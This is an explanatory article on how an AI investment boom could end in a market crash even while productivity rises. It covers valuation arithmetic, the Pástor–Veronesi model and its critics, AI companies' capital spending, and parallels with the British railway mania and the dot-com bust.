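# AI bubble scenarios: how a productivity boom could still end in a market crash

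## What is an AI bubble scenario?

An AI bubble scenario describes how the prices of AI-related assets could collapse and what would then happen to the wider economy. Banks, fund managers and independent research firms have published many of these scenarios since late 2025. A crash in share prices is easy to explain if the technology fails, but harder to explain if AI does what its developers promised and people produce more per hour of work.

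The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is a rough precedent for a productivity boom that ends in a market crash. Telecommunications companies laid enormous lengths of optical fibre during those years. *Imagining the Unthinkable for AI Investors*, from the American brokerage firm LPL, points out that this fibre later helped create the modern internet but earned disappointing returns for the people who had paid for it. An article in Asia Times argues that other technology booms also brought real changes, and that bubbles formed because investors expected companies to turn popularity into lasting profit sooner and more fully than they could.

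### The basic terms

The fundamental value of an asset is what its expected future payments are worth today. A toll bridge, for example, is worth today's value of the tolls its owners expect to collect, minus costs. To calculate that value, investors apply a discount rate, which is the yearly return they demand. An investor who demands 10% a year will pay $100 now for $110 in a year. The rate matters far more when the payment is distant. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 due in twenty years is worth about $38 today, and at 10% it is worth about $15. Shares in young AI companies are sensitive to the discount rate because most of the profits that would justify their prices lie years ahead.

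A bubble is a period in which prices stand well above what the assets' likely future earnings can justify. For example, a share in a data-centre company is in a bubble if the company's likely profits support a price of $40 but investors pay $100 because they hope to resell it at $120. Donovan (2026), chief economist at the wealth management arm of the Swiss bank UBS, instead makes irrationality the defining feature in *Anatomy of an AI reckoning*, and adds that investments made during a bubble by definition fail to achieve what their promoters promised. This is a common way to talk about bubbles, but it has two drawbacks. First, shares can be too expensive even when the buyer is rational, as may be true of a fund manager who buys them because clients would otherwise leave. Second, "fail to achieve what their promoters promised" covers both a data centre that does not work and one that works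 perfectly but earns too little, and the difference matters to everyone except the shareholders.

The definition by price also has a drawback, because nobody can observe fundamental value directly. It depends on future earnings, so well-informed people can disagree about whether a bubble exists until long after they have bought or sold. Analysts therefore rely on indirect signs, such as the price-to-earnings ratio, which is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) observed that for leading AI shares the ratio based on past earnings was higher than the ratio based on forecast earnings. For example, a $100 share that earned $2 last year and is forecast to earn $4 next year has ratios of 50 and 25. The gap reflects optimism about growth, but the ratios cannot show whether that optimism is warranted.

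Productivity means output per hour worked. An insurance office that settles 60 claims in the hours it once needed for 40 has raised its productivity by half. The increase is the same whether the benefit goes to the insurer's owners, its remaining staff, its customers through lower premiums, or the company that sold it the software.

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, such as the chips Microsoft buys and the buildings it puts up to house them. It doesn't include the pay of Microsoft's sales staff. A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that run the largest data-centre networks. Amazon, for example, uses its computing power for its own shop and also rents it to other businesses. Private credit consists of loans to companies from investment funds rather than from banks or public bond markets. For example, a fund might collect money from pension schemes and lend $500 million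 of it to a data-centre developer.

### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome, such as "There is a 15% chance that American share prices will end 2027 at least 30% below their peak." If someone makes enough forecasts, others can check their track record. A scenario describes one possible future, which need not be the most likely. Each step has to follow plausibly from the one before, but the author can leave the probability open. A stress test calculates the losses that banks or funds would suffer under a specified bad scenario. For example, a central bank might tell lenders to suppose that share prices halve and unemployment reaches 10%, and each lender would then work out how many of its loans would go unpaid.

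Most published accounts of an AI crash are scenarios in this sense, and are usually presented as such. Donovan gives a "theoretical timeline" that uses intervals before and after T, the moment the bubble bursts, instead of calendar dates. Six months before T, enthusiasm draws money and materials into AI and makes it more expensive to finance anything else. In the first week after T, the trouble stays mostly within financial markets. Job losses emerge after about two months, and by six months, shares with no direct connection to AI begin to recover.

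*AI economic scenarios*, from the British fund manager Schroders, describes two scenarios that begin the same way. Capital spending and share prices keep rising for much of 2026, until investors begin to doubt late in the year that technology companies can earn an adequate return. In "AI Bust", the doubts prove right. In "AI Boom", the technology is transformative and profitable, and firms rush to adopt it. Schroders deliberately made the boom extreme to bring out its long-term consequences. This is reasonable in a scenario, though it would be a serious fault in a forecast, as long as readers remember that the extremity was a choice. The best-known example, CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), opens with the warning that it is "a scenario, not a prediction".

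Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast when it contains precise numbers. S&P Global wrote in a headline that the bursting of an AI bubble would wipe out 2.5 million jobs in the American technology sector. That figure applies only if the bubble bursts. For someone who gives a burst a one-in-ten chance, and expects no such losses otherwise, the expected loss is 250,000 jobs. At even odds it is 1.25 million, so the same scenario is compatible with either mild concern or alarm.

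### Three stories about a crash

In the simplest scenario, AI falls short technically. The systems stop improving, or make too many errors for firms to rely on them, and the profits investors expected never come. The crash is unsurprising because there is no productivity boom. This scenario has the fewest supporters among people who study the market. *A New Kind of AI Worry*, from the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, notes that few analysts doubt the technical progress of recent years, but many find the leading companies' valuations hard to justify.

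That worry about valuations belongs to the overpayment scenario, in which AI works but earns its investors less than they paid for. LPL's analysts ask whether the hyperscalers are building a lasting advantage over competitors or are stuck in an arms race whose benefits will go to their customers. Such a race could produce excellent and very cheap AI, which would benefit nearly everyone who uses it but hurt those who financed it. The bust that Schroders describes also fits this scenario, since it depends on whether technology companies can make enough money from AI.

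Investors can also be right about AI as a whole and still overpay. Suppose two companies are competing for a market that will be worth $1 trillion to the winner, and investors value each company at $700 billion. Together the shares cost $1.4 trillion, which is too much even if the market grows as hoped. Dhaval Joshi, until recently a strategist at the London firm BCA Research, thinks mistakes like this are the main pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that he expects a rapid series of smaller bubbles rather than a single large one, as investors repeatedly misjudge who will capture the value of AI and then correct themselves. If he is right, many AI investors could lose heavily without the whole market crashing at once.

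In the displacement scenario, AI replaces so many well-paid workers that spending and loan repayments fall, and the loss of income then spreads to companies and lenders that may have had little to do with AI. Schroders' boom scenario contains the beginnings of this. Its economists assume that American productivity grows by around 3.5% a year while population growth and the share of people who work or look for work stay the same, and they conclude that unemployment would rise.

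Whether higher productivity displaces workers depends on how fast output grows. If output per hour rises by 3.5% in a year and total output by only 2.5%, firms need about 1% fewer hours of work. If people and businesses buy 3.5% more, firms need as many hours as before. Large-scale displacement therefore requires demand to lag behind what the economy can produce, and most of the disagreement about these scenarios is over whether it would. Schroders expects robust growth in its boom scenario and calls the outlook for consumption less clear, but describes nothing close to a financial collapse. CitriniResearch extends the reasoning to a scenario that ends in a financial collapse.

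In the displacement scenario, the overpriced assets are the ones whose buyers assumed professionals would keep earning their salaries, such as mortgages on expensive houses or shares in companies that sell to well-off households. Those prices looked justified while the salaries seemed secure. "Bubble" is a slightly awkward word for this scenario because the shares of AI companies need not be overpriced.

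A sudden improvement in AI that businesses were eager to pay for would help investors in the overpayment scenario by bringing in the missing revenue, but in the displacement scenario it would speed up the layoffs. Impressive results from AI laboratories are therefore good evidence against technical failure and rather weak evidence against a crash. Only overpayment and displacement can explain how a crash might happen during a productivity boom, and a mixture of the two is possible.

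### The size of the boom at the end of 2026

Four hyperscalers account for much of the money. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together made just over $200 billion in capital expenditures in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025 they spent $410 billion, according to a Financial Times tally cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported at the end of October that, for 2026, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, more than three and a half times the 2024 figure. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, planned to spend up to $88 billion more.

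Part of the increase in spending reflects higher prices rather than more computing power. Earlier in 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to more expensive memory chips and other components, Tom's Hardware reported.

Optimists answer that customers are paying. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the Financial Times that "the bear thesis is garbage" and that recent revenue growth justified the spending. Google's cloud business had just reported quarterly revenue of $20 billion, 63% more than a year before, and a backlog of signed contracts worth $460 billion. These figures make it hard to argue that there is no demand, but they don't show whether the eventual profit will exceed the cost, because revenue doesn't account for expenses and cloud customers buy many services besides AI.

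The strain shows in free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that it was negative in the third quarter of 2026 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but not at Microsoft. Negative free cash flow is normal during a building programme and does not prove that the programme is a mistake, but the company must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to continue. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed the fall partly to worry about AI spending and partly to a poor outlook from the chipmaker Intel.

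Yearly spending understates what the companies have promised to pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reported a Bloomberg count of future commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle, which included $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion in other orders. The total is hard to interpret because some of the leases run for 30 years, each company reports its commitments in its own way, and part of the money is unrelated to data centres. Using a different method, Morgan Stanley's analysts found that seven companies had roughly $3 trillion of commitments not yet on their balance sheets, on top of about $770 billion of debts and leases already there, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The two counts cover many of the same contracts, so adding them together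 would count those contracts twice.

In November 2026 Anthropic, the AI developer behind the Claude models, sold shares on the stock market for the first time. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reported for the Associated Press that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. Anthropic was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules. It had also committed, through leases and other agreements, to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months. The company itself sold about 956 million of the shares, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. That would cover little more than a year of its commitments, and the rest will have to come from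 customers, lenders or further share sales.

Anthropic's first day of trading showed that a share price can be only loosely tied to estimates of fundamental value. At the offer price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50 a share, or $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's likely profits over the next twenty years are very unlikely to have risen by a third overnight and then fallen by an eighth by the close.

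## How can AI raise productivity while its investors lose money?

Small changes in investors' expectations can move a share price a long way, even when the expectations are sensible throughout. The simplest formula for the fundamental value of a share is:

P = D / (r − g)

P is the share's value today, D is the payment its owner expects over the next year, r is the discount rate, and g is the yearly rate at which investors expect that payment to grow forever. The formula takes an endless series of payments (D after one year, D × (1 + g) after two, and so on), discounts each to today's value at the rate r, and adds them up. It works only if r is larger than g, because otherwise the sum has no limit.

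Suppose a company will pay $3 a share next year, investors demand a return of 9% a year, and they expect the payment to grow by 6% a year. The share is worth 3 / (0.09 − 0.06), or $100. Now suppose they lower their growth forecast to 5%. The payment would still double about every fourteen years, but the share is now worth 3 / 0.04, or $75. If investors also begin to demand 10% instead of 9%, the value drops to $60. The share has lost 40% of its value, although the company is still growing and next year's payment hasn't changed.

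This method is unsuitable for valuing a real AI company, because no company grows at a constant rate forever and many young ones pay their shareholders nothing. Analysts usually forecast profits year by year instead, but their valuations are also sensitive to r and g.

Productivity doesn't appear in the formula. Higher output per hour helps shareholders only if it increases the payments from the particular company they own, and it can come with a higher r. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which optimism about a technology increases the demand for investment, which pushes up interest rates across the economy.

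### Dividing the gains between users and sellers

Suppose, for illustration, that AI saves its users $500 billion in a year, mostly in working time, and the companies that sell AI collect $100 billion of that. The sellers pay $40 billion in running costs such as electricity and write off $200 billion of equipment that has lost its value. Users gain $400 billion and sellers lose $140 billion, so society as a whole gains $260 billion. The $100 billion payment doesn't affect society's total because it only moves money from users to sellers.

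The table shows what happens to the same technology at three different prices.

| Sellers collect | Users gain | Sellers gain or lose | Society gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 billion | $260 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $100 billion | $400 billion | −$140 billion | $260 billion |
| $40 billion | $460 billion | −$200 billion | $260 billion |

Sellers might accept the bottom row because they have already paid for the equipment. Once a data centre is built, its owner is better off operating it at any price above running costs than switching it off. If several owners with spare capacity compete for the same customers, the price can fall most of the way to those costs. The service continues, so users may not notice the shareholders' losses.

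But sellers can't lose $140 billion every year. Companies that expect to recover only $60 billion of each $200 billion they spend will stop replacing old equipment, and then prices will rise or the service will get worse. So the example describes a bust of a few years. In Caballero's model, the lasting effect depends on when the correction comes. If it comes before investment passes a certain threshold, the economy returns to its old, lower level of capital. If it comes later, share prices fall but the equipment stays in use and workers earn higher wages.

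### Why sellers might keep so little

In *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) compared AI with three earlier technologies. In his "Virtual Reality Scenario", AI turns out not to be useful enough, like the virtual worlds on which Meta spent $77 billion. Smith thinks this is unlikely because most people who try AI keep using it. In the "Railroad Scenario", AI eventually creates all the value its supporters promise, but too slowly for companies to repay what they borrowed. In the "Airline Scenario", AI works and creates value quickly, but the companies that make the models capture little of it and end up with low profit margins, as airlines did.

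Smith presents the airline case as a neglected possibility. In a commentary also titled *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) considers it the most likely of the three. He argues that competitors can enter the market fairly easily and that large sellers have no great cost advantage over small ones, so competition pushes prices down towards the cost of serving one more customer.

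DeLong also expects Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft to give away good-enough AI to protect their very profitable businesses, which a popular AI assistant could take away. Microsoft did the same with its web browser when Netscape threatened its business in the 1990s. His argument seems right for everyday uses such as searching and shopping, but it's less convincing for a law firm or a software company, which might pay a lot for a model that makes fewer mistakes than the free one.

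Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. Anyone can download and run one, so its developer can't stop other companies from selling access to it cheaply. Servaas Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, compared the prices of two well-known models. OpenAI's o1 cost $7.50 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), while DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from China, cost $0.14. A news website that used 500 million tokens a month to summarise articles would have paid $3,750 for o1 and $70 for R1. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why a cheap rival can put pressure on prices even if customers don't switch to it, as long as they could.

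Prices have also fallen across the industry. Storm puts the price of a million tokens at about $20 in late 2022 and $0.40 in August 2025, a drop of 98%. Lower prices don't hurt sellers if customers buy enough extra, and a typical business query did grow from under 220 tokens in 2021 to around 22,000 in 2025. Storm treats this growth mainly as a cost problem. That is fair where users pay a flat fee or nothing, as about 95% of ChatGPT's users did at the time, but customers who pay by the token also bring in more revenue when they use more. Storm's conclusion that the spending cannot possibly pay off is much stronger than this evidence supports.

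How long the chips last may matter as much as the price of tokens. Storm thinks they could become economically obsolete within two or three years. *AI Bubble*, by the finance professors Landoni and Wang (2025, updated October 2026), gives a range of three to six. In the illustration above, sellers had $60 billion left after running costs. If they earn that every year and their $200 billion of equipment lasts five years, the equipment costs them $40 billion a year and they make an annual profit of $20 billion. If it lasts only two years, it costs $100 billion a year and they lose $40 billion. They break even at three years and four months, so the investment could make or lose money within the range of these estimates.

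Landoni and Wang point out that shortages of electricity, building permits and components limit how fast anyone can add computing power. While those shortages last, owners of working data centres can charge more, and the industry may be unable to overbuild as badly as its budgets suggest.

### A boom and bust with rational investors

In all of these cases, companies earn less than their investors hoped. University of Chicago economists Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argued in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that shares could also fall when a technology succeeds and nobody has made a mistake. Their paper has drawn new attention during the AI boom, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a conference about it in October 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025).

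Their model has a large "old economy" and a tiny "new economy" of firms that try out a new technology. Nobody knows whether the technology would raise or lower productivity, or by how much. Investors learn by watching the new firms, and eventually the old economy either adopts the technology permanently or doesn't adopt it.

At first, uncertainty makes the new firms' shares more valuable. The valuation formula shows roughly why. With D = $3 and r = 9%, a share in a company certain to grow by 5% a year is worth $75. If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the share is worth either $50 or $150, which averages $100. Average growth is still 5%, but the faster rate adds $75 to the share's value while the slower rate takes away only $25. Investors don't demand much extra return for this risk, because the new firms are a very small part of their wealth and a failure would do little damage elsewhere.

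Good news then raises expected profits and share prices, but it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once banks, factories and hospitals all depend on it, a disappointment would hurt nearly every company at once. Investors could no longer protect themselves by owning a variety of shares, so they demand a higher return. Late in the revolution, this higher discount rate outweighs the good news about profits, and share prices fall. In the formula, if growth stays at 6% and r rises from 9% to 10%, the share falls from $100 to $75.

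The mathematics of the model shows the reversal quite clearly. The logarithm of a new firm's market value, relative to the book value of its capital, includes one term for uncertainty:

- with no prospect of adoption, the term is ½A²σ²
- after adoption, it is ½(1 − 2γ)A²σ²

Here σ² is the variance of investors' beliefs about the productivity gain, A grows with the time remaining, and γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4 in their main simulations, so the multiplier on A²σ² goes from +0.5 to −3.5, which means that uncertainty about the technology first raises the price and later lowers it.

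Rational investors in the model can't foresee the fall and sell before it, because they don't know they are living through a revolution. At the outset, the chance of adoption is only about 2%. Most new technologies are never adopted, and their shares show no such boom and bust. On average across all 50,000 of Pástor and Veronesi's simulated histories, investors earned exactly the returns they had expected. The boom and bust appears only when someone looks back and picks out the technologies that succeeded, as historians naturally do. Prices in the model never exceed fundamental value, so the crash it describes doesn't follow a bubble.

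The simple version of the model treats all extra output as profit. Pástor and Veronesi accept that this is unrealistic because they think workers and consumers receive most of the gains from a new technology in the long run. They report similar price movements in a version where the extra profits are temporary.

### The railway evidence

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railways before the Civil War. It was far from obvious in the 1830s and 1840s that railways would replace canals and wagons, but it was fairly clear by the late 1850s. The network grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and the first railway bridge across the Mississippi opened in 1856.

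Meanwhile, railway shares lost 58.3% between June 1853 and October 1857, and other shares lost 33.9%. This fits the prediction that both groups fall and new-technology shares fall further. Railway shares also became much more sensitive to the rest of the market. When other shares rose or fell by 1%, railway shares moved the same way by about 0.2% on average in 1850 and about 1.8% in 1856. That is what should happen if a risk confined to one industry is becoming a risk to the whole economy.

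The evidence is suggestive, but it has weaknesses. Usable returns exist for at most five railway companies in any month before 1848. A banking panic, falling grain prices and an embezzlement scandal at a large financial company also occurred in 1857. Pástor and Veronesi correctly reply that shares had begun to fall months before the panic, but an ordinary credit squeeze could also explain much of the fall. They concede that their model can't explain overinvestment, such as the unused optical fibre of the 1990s, and that irrational behaviour may have played a part.

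Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran Pástor and Veronesi's code and found that, under its main settings, share prices crash only if the economy must decide on adoption at one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can shift the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption, and discount rates jump. If firms can adopt whenever they like, each piece of good news brings adoption only slightly closer. Discount rates then rise gradually, higher profits outweigh the increase, and share prices keep climbing. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that their results survived this change, but they showed only the ratio of market value to book value. That ratio falls, but share prices still rise because book value grows faster than the ratio declines.

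Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the mechanism in real data. It should make share prices fall while profits are still improving, but in the dot-com crash prices and profits fell together. Among companies held by five AI-focused funds, both rose until December 2025, even though AI was already spreading through the economy. They conclude that if AI shares crash, this mechanism is unlikely to be the reason.

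This weakens a recent warning from economists at the European Central Bank. In *The AI boom*, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational, unless profits grow strongly enough to prevent it. Their explanation for rational prices relies on Pástor and Veronesi's disputed model. Their other explanation, that overconfident investors have pushed prices too high, doesn't depend on that model but does require investors to be wrong.

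### The case that current prices are justified

Some economists think investors are broadly right. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026), in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*, compare AI shares to options, whose owners can gain far more than they can lose. On this view, a high price reflects both companies' current profits and the chance that AI will transform whole industries. The reasoning is the same as in the example with 3% and 7% growth. It is sound, but it can justify almost any price unless someone estimates how likely the good outcomes are.

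Earnings provide a more testable version of the case. Landoni and Wang report that in October 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, traded at 19.0 times its forecast earnings for the next year, slightly below its five-year average of 19.8. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, traded at about 18 times, which does not seem to reflect mania. If Nvidia paid out all its profit and investors demanded a 9% annual return, the valuation formula would imply that they expected growth of only 3.4% a year after the forecast year. If it paid out half, the implied growth would be about 6.2%.

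Stocks look more expensive when their prices are compared with past earnings instead of forecasts. The S&P 500 stood at 41 times its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, close to the ratio at the height of the dot-com boom. The lower ratios also depend on the forecasts coming true. If Nvidia's profit turned out to be half the forecast, its ratio would be 36 instead of 18. Its profit depends heavily on hyperscalers' capital spending, so its low ratio is reassuring only if they can afford to keep buying.

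Landoni and Wang estimate what that would take. They start with the roughly $732.5 billion that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend in 2026, and apply two methods:

- **Harris Kupperman**, an investor who is sceptical of the boom, assumes that the assets last ten years on average and that 25 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after direct costs. The equipment then loses about $73 billion in value each year, and covering that alone takes $293 billion of yearly revenue. Earning a 20% return as well takes $879 billion.
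- **Boston Consulting Group** estimates that every $42.1 billion of data-centre construction needs $15 billion of yearly revenue to cover all costs, including the cost of capital. That comes to $261 billion.

Landoni and Wang suspect that Kupperman's assumptions are too harsh. Both totals are also somewhat too high for AI alone, because part of the $732.5 billion will go to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. But the totals cover only one year of spending. If the four companies spend as much again in 2027, the revenue they need will roughly double, because they will still have to recover the cost of the 2026 equipment.

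In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor David Cahn reaches a similar figure using a different method. He takes Nvidia's projected yearly sales to data centres, doubles them to include buildings and other equipment, and doubles them again to leave a 50% margin for the companies that run the data centres and sell the AI. The result is $1.5 trillion of revenue over the lifetime of one year's investment. Spread over five years, that is $300 billion a year, near the lower end of Landoni and Wang's range.

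The consulting firm Bain estimated that AI would need $6 trillion in yearly revenue worldwide by 2031 to support its demand for computing, while existing applications could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion (Open Magazine, *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*). New products such as robots and autonomous systems would have to supply the rest. Quinn (2026) argues in Bain's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI must do more than boost productivity to justify the investment.

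AI's productivity gains may be worth less than the revenue AI companies need. Santaniello and Moroz (2026), in *Modelling AI’s macroeconomic impact*, expect generative AI to make the American economy about 3.5% more productive over the next decade. The same gain across the world economy, which produces roughly $120 trillion a year, would be worth $4.2 trillion a year. That is less than Bain's $6 trillion, even if AI companies captured all of it. The comparison is rough, because AI companies can also earn revenue by replacing software and services that customers already pay for. Some published estimates of the productivity gain exceed 12%, which would be worth more than $14 trillion a year. AI companies could then collect their $6 trillion and leave more than half of the gain to everyone else, but they would need the money by 2031, and the 12% is a long-run estimate.

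## Did earlier technologies keep raising productivity after their crashes?

Railways in Britain and the internet in America both became more useful after investors lost fortunes on them. The fall in share prices didn't damage the bridges or cables, so they stayed in use. Official statistics show that productivity kept growing after the internet crash, but the evidence for the railways is mostly about traffic rather than productivity.

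### The British railway boom

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, most of it from an earlier boom in the 1830s. Interest rates were low, harvests were good and traffic was growing fast. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, compiled an index of established railway companies' shares, which rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 on August 8, 1845. That autumn, potato blight struck and promoters proposed hundreds of new lines that would compete with existing ones. The index lost 18% by the end of November. It was fairly stable in 1846, then declined steadily and ended 1850 at 734, 57% below its peak. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) uses a different index, which fell 64%.

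Railway building peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, because investors paid for their shares in instalments. As Odlyzko (2012) explains in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, the buyer of a £20 share might put down £1 and owe the rest whenever the company called for it. Someone with £100 could buy 100 shares and owe another £1,900. Many investors struggled to pay, and promoters abandoned many schemes, according to the history website Railway Mania. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line, and companies built roughly half of that by the early 1850s. The network still tripled, from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851.

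The new lines cost more and earned less than promised. Promoters had said that a mile would cost about £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10% of its cost, before wages, coal and repairs. Odlyzko found that a mile actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a year, or 2.5% to 5% of its cost, again before running costs.

Customers used the railways more even as the shares fell. Between 1847 and 1850, the ten largest companies doubled their receipts from goods and earned 17% more from passengers. Their mileage grew even faster, by 110%, so receipts per mile fell. Average dividends at the established companies dropped from 7.3% of the shares' face value to 2.9%. Traffic is only indirect evidence of productivity, but a merchant who can move goods by rail in hours instead of days needs less stock and fewer carters. The network kept growing, reaching about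 20,000 miles around 1920. Trains from London to Leeds and Edinburgh still use the main line of the Great Northern Railway, which Parliament authorised in 1846.

Shareholders bore most of the losses. Someone who bought shares in the established companies at the peak and held them until the end of 1850 lost about 44%, even after dividends. Charlotte Brontë, who lost heavily herself, wrote that many people were "deprived almost of their daily bread". Passengers gained from lower fares and a larger network, and landowners, engineers and lawyers profited from the construction. In 1847 the railways employed about twice as many building labourers as the army had soldiers.

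Lenders lost fairly little. Parliament limited how much a railway company could borrow, so there were few bankruptcies, and individual investors supplied almost all of the money. The limits seem to have kept debt to a modest share of the total, about a quarter for the lines begun in the 1830s, with shares making up the rest.

The recession was mild too. Dimsdale and Thomas (2019), in *Metrics and Turning Points of Cycles 1660–2018*, estimate that British output fell by 1.2% between 1845 and 1847 and by 0.9% between 1849 and 1850. These falls rank 62nd and 65th among the 72 contractions they identify since 1660. British output has fallen by an average of 2.5% in the first year of a recession, according to Economics Observatory's *Three centuries of UK business cycles*.

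Railways were only partly to blame even for this. Britain had to pay for imported food after bad harvests, which drained the Bank of England's reserves, and in April 1847 the Bank raised interest rates and restricted its lending. Merchants had also bet on high corn prices and lost money when a good harvest was on its way, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog. Their failures forced several provincial banks to close, as described in Bank Underground's *The ghost of crises past, present and future* (2016). But NIESR's *A History of UK Banking Crises* counted bank failures year by year and found too few in 1847 to call it a banking crisis.

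Historians disagree about whether investors should have seen the losses coming. Campbell compared railways with other companies in each of 417 weeks, and on current dividends alone the railways looked overpriced in 80 of them. The overpricing disappeared when he allowed for the next two years of dividend growth, but came back in 41 weeks when he allowed for six. He concludes that investors forecast the near future well and the more distant future badly. His test uses the dividends companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected, which may give investors too much credit. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would be too little demand. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested whether the growing likelihood of mass adoption explained the price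 pattern, as Pástor and Veronesi's theory would suggest, and found little evidence that it did.

If Campbell is right, a low ratio of share price to next year's forecast earnings offers only limited reassurance about AI shares. Railway investors in 1845 could have pointed to rising dividends, but dividends rose for only two more years.

### The dot-com and telecoms boom

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 78%, from 5,049 on March 10, 2000, to 1,114 on October 9, 2002, and took until 2015 to regain its peak. During the boom, internet start-ups such as the pet-supplies shop Pets.com had raised most of their money by selling shares, so their shareholders took the loss when they failed. Telecommunications companies had instead borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre.

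Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but executives at WorldCom, one of the largest of these companies, said it was doubling every 100 days. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the rate they claimed and eightfold at the actual rate. By one widely quoted estimate, operators in 2002 were using about 3% of the long-distance fibre installed in the United States.

The 3% figure exaggerates the waste. Digging the trench accounts for most of the cost of a fibre route, so it makes sense to put in spare strands while the ground is open. Engineers had also learned to send far more data down each strand. Odlyzko (2010) estimates in *This time is different* that about $100 billion was wasted on American long-distance fibre, far less than the trillions that shareholders lost.

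Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion, after admitting to accounting fraud. Bondholders lost heavily, but many were insurers, pension schemes and investment funds rather than banks, and no major American bank collapsed as a result. Internet users and later companies benefited. *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that newcomers bought fibre at bargain prices.

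The American recession lasted from March to November 2001, and output fell by less than half a percent. The labour market took longer to recover, and unemployment rose from 4.3% in March 2001 to 6.3% in June 2003. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. The Bank of England, by contrast, had raised its rate in the spring of 1847.

Information technology kept raising productivity after the dot-com crash, but the fast growth lasted only about five more years. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by about 2.2% a year from 1990 to 2000, with most of the acceleration in the second half of the decade, and by about 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007. It rose by around 4% in 2002, the year the Nasdaq hit bottom, partly because employers cut staff faster than output, which raises output per hour even without new technology. Growth slowed from about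 2005 and averaged roughly 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

### Why some crashes spread

The size of the fall in prices is a poor guide to the size of the recession. In the 1820s British investors put £43 million, slightly over 10% of a year's national output, into Latin American mines and government loans, and the public later considered nearly all of it lost. Relative to the economy, that was perhaps a third of what they later spent on the railways, but more than 100 banks failed in 1825 and 1826, and output fell by 5.4%.

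| Crash | What lost value | What happened to banks | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1825–26 | Latin American mines and loans | More than 100 failed | 5.4% |
| Britain, 1845–50 | Railway shares, by 57–64% | Some closed, but too few for a banking crisis | 1.2%, later 0.9% |
| United States, 2000–02 | Nasdaq shares, by 78% | No major bank failed | Under 0.5% |
| United States, 2007–09 | Houses, by about a quarter | Hundreds failed or needed rescue | About 4% |

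Debt can spread the damage from a failed investment beyond its shareholders. For example, a company might spend $100 million on a project that turns out to be worth $40 million. If shareholders provided all the money, they bear the entire $60 million loss. If they put in $20 million and a bank lent the other $80 million, the shareholders lose $20 million and the bank loses $40 million. A bank with only $30 million of its own capital is now insolvent. It stops lending to bakeries and builders that had nothing to do with the project, and its depositors may rush to withdraw their money.

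Four crashes are too few to prove a rule, and recessions also cause banks to fail. Still, the size of the losses doesn't easily explain the contrast between 1825 and 1847. Shares in other British companies lost little value in the railway crash. Campbell's index of them fell from 1,158 when railway shares peaked to 1,126 at the end of 1850.

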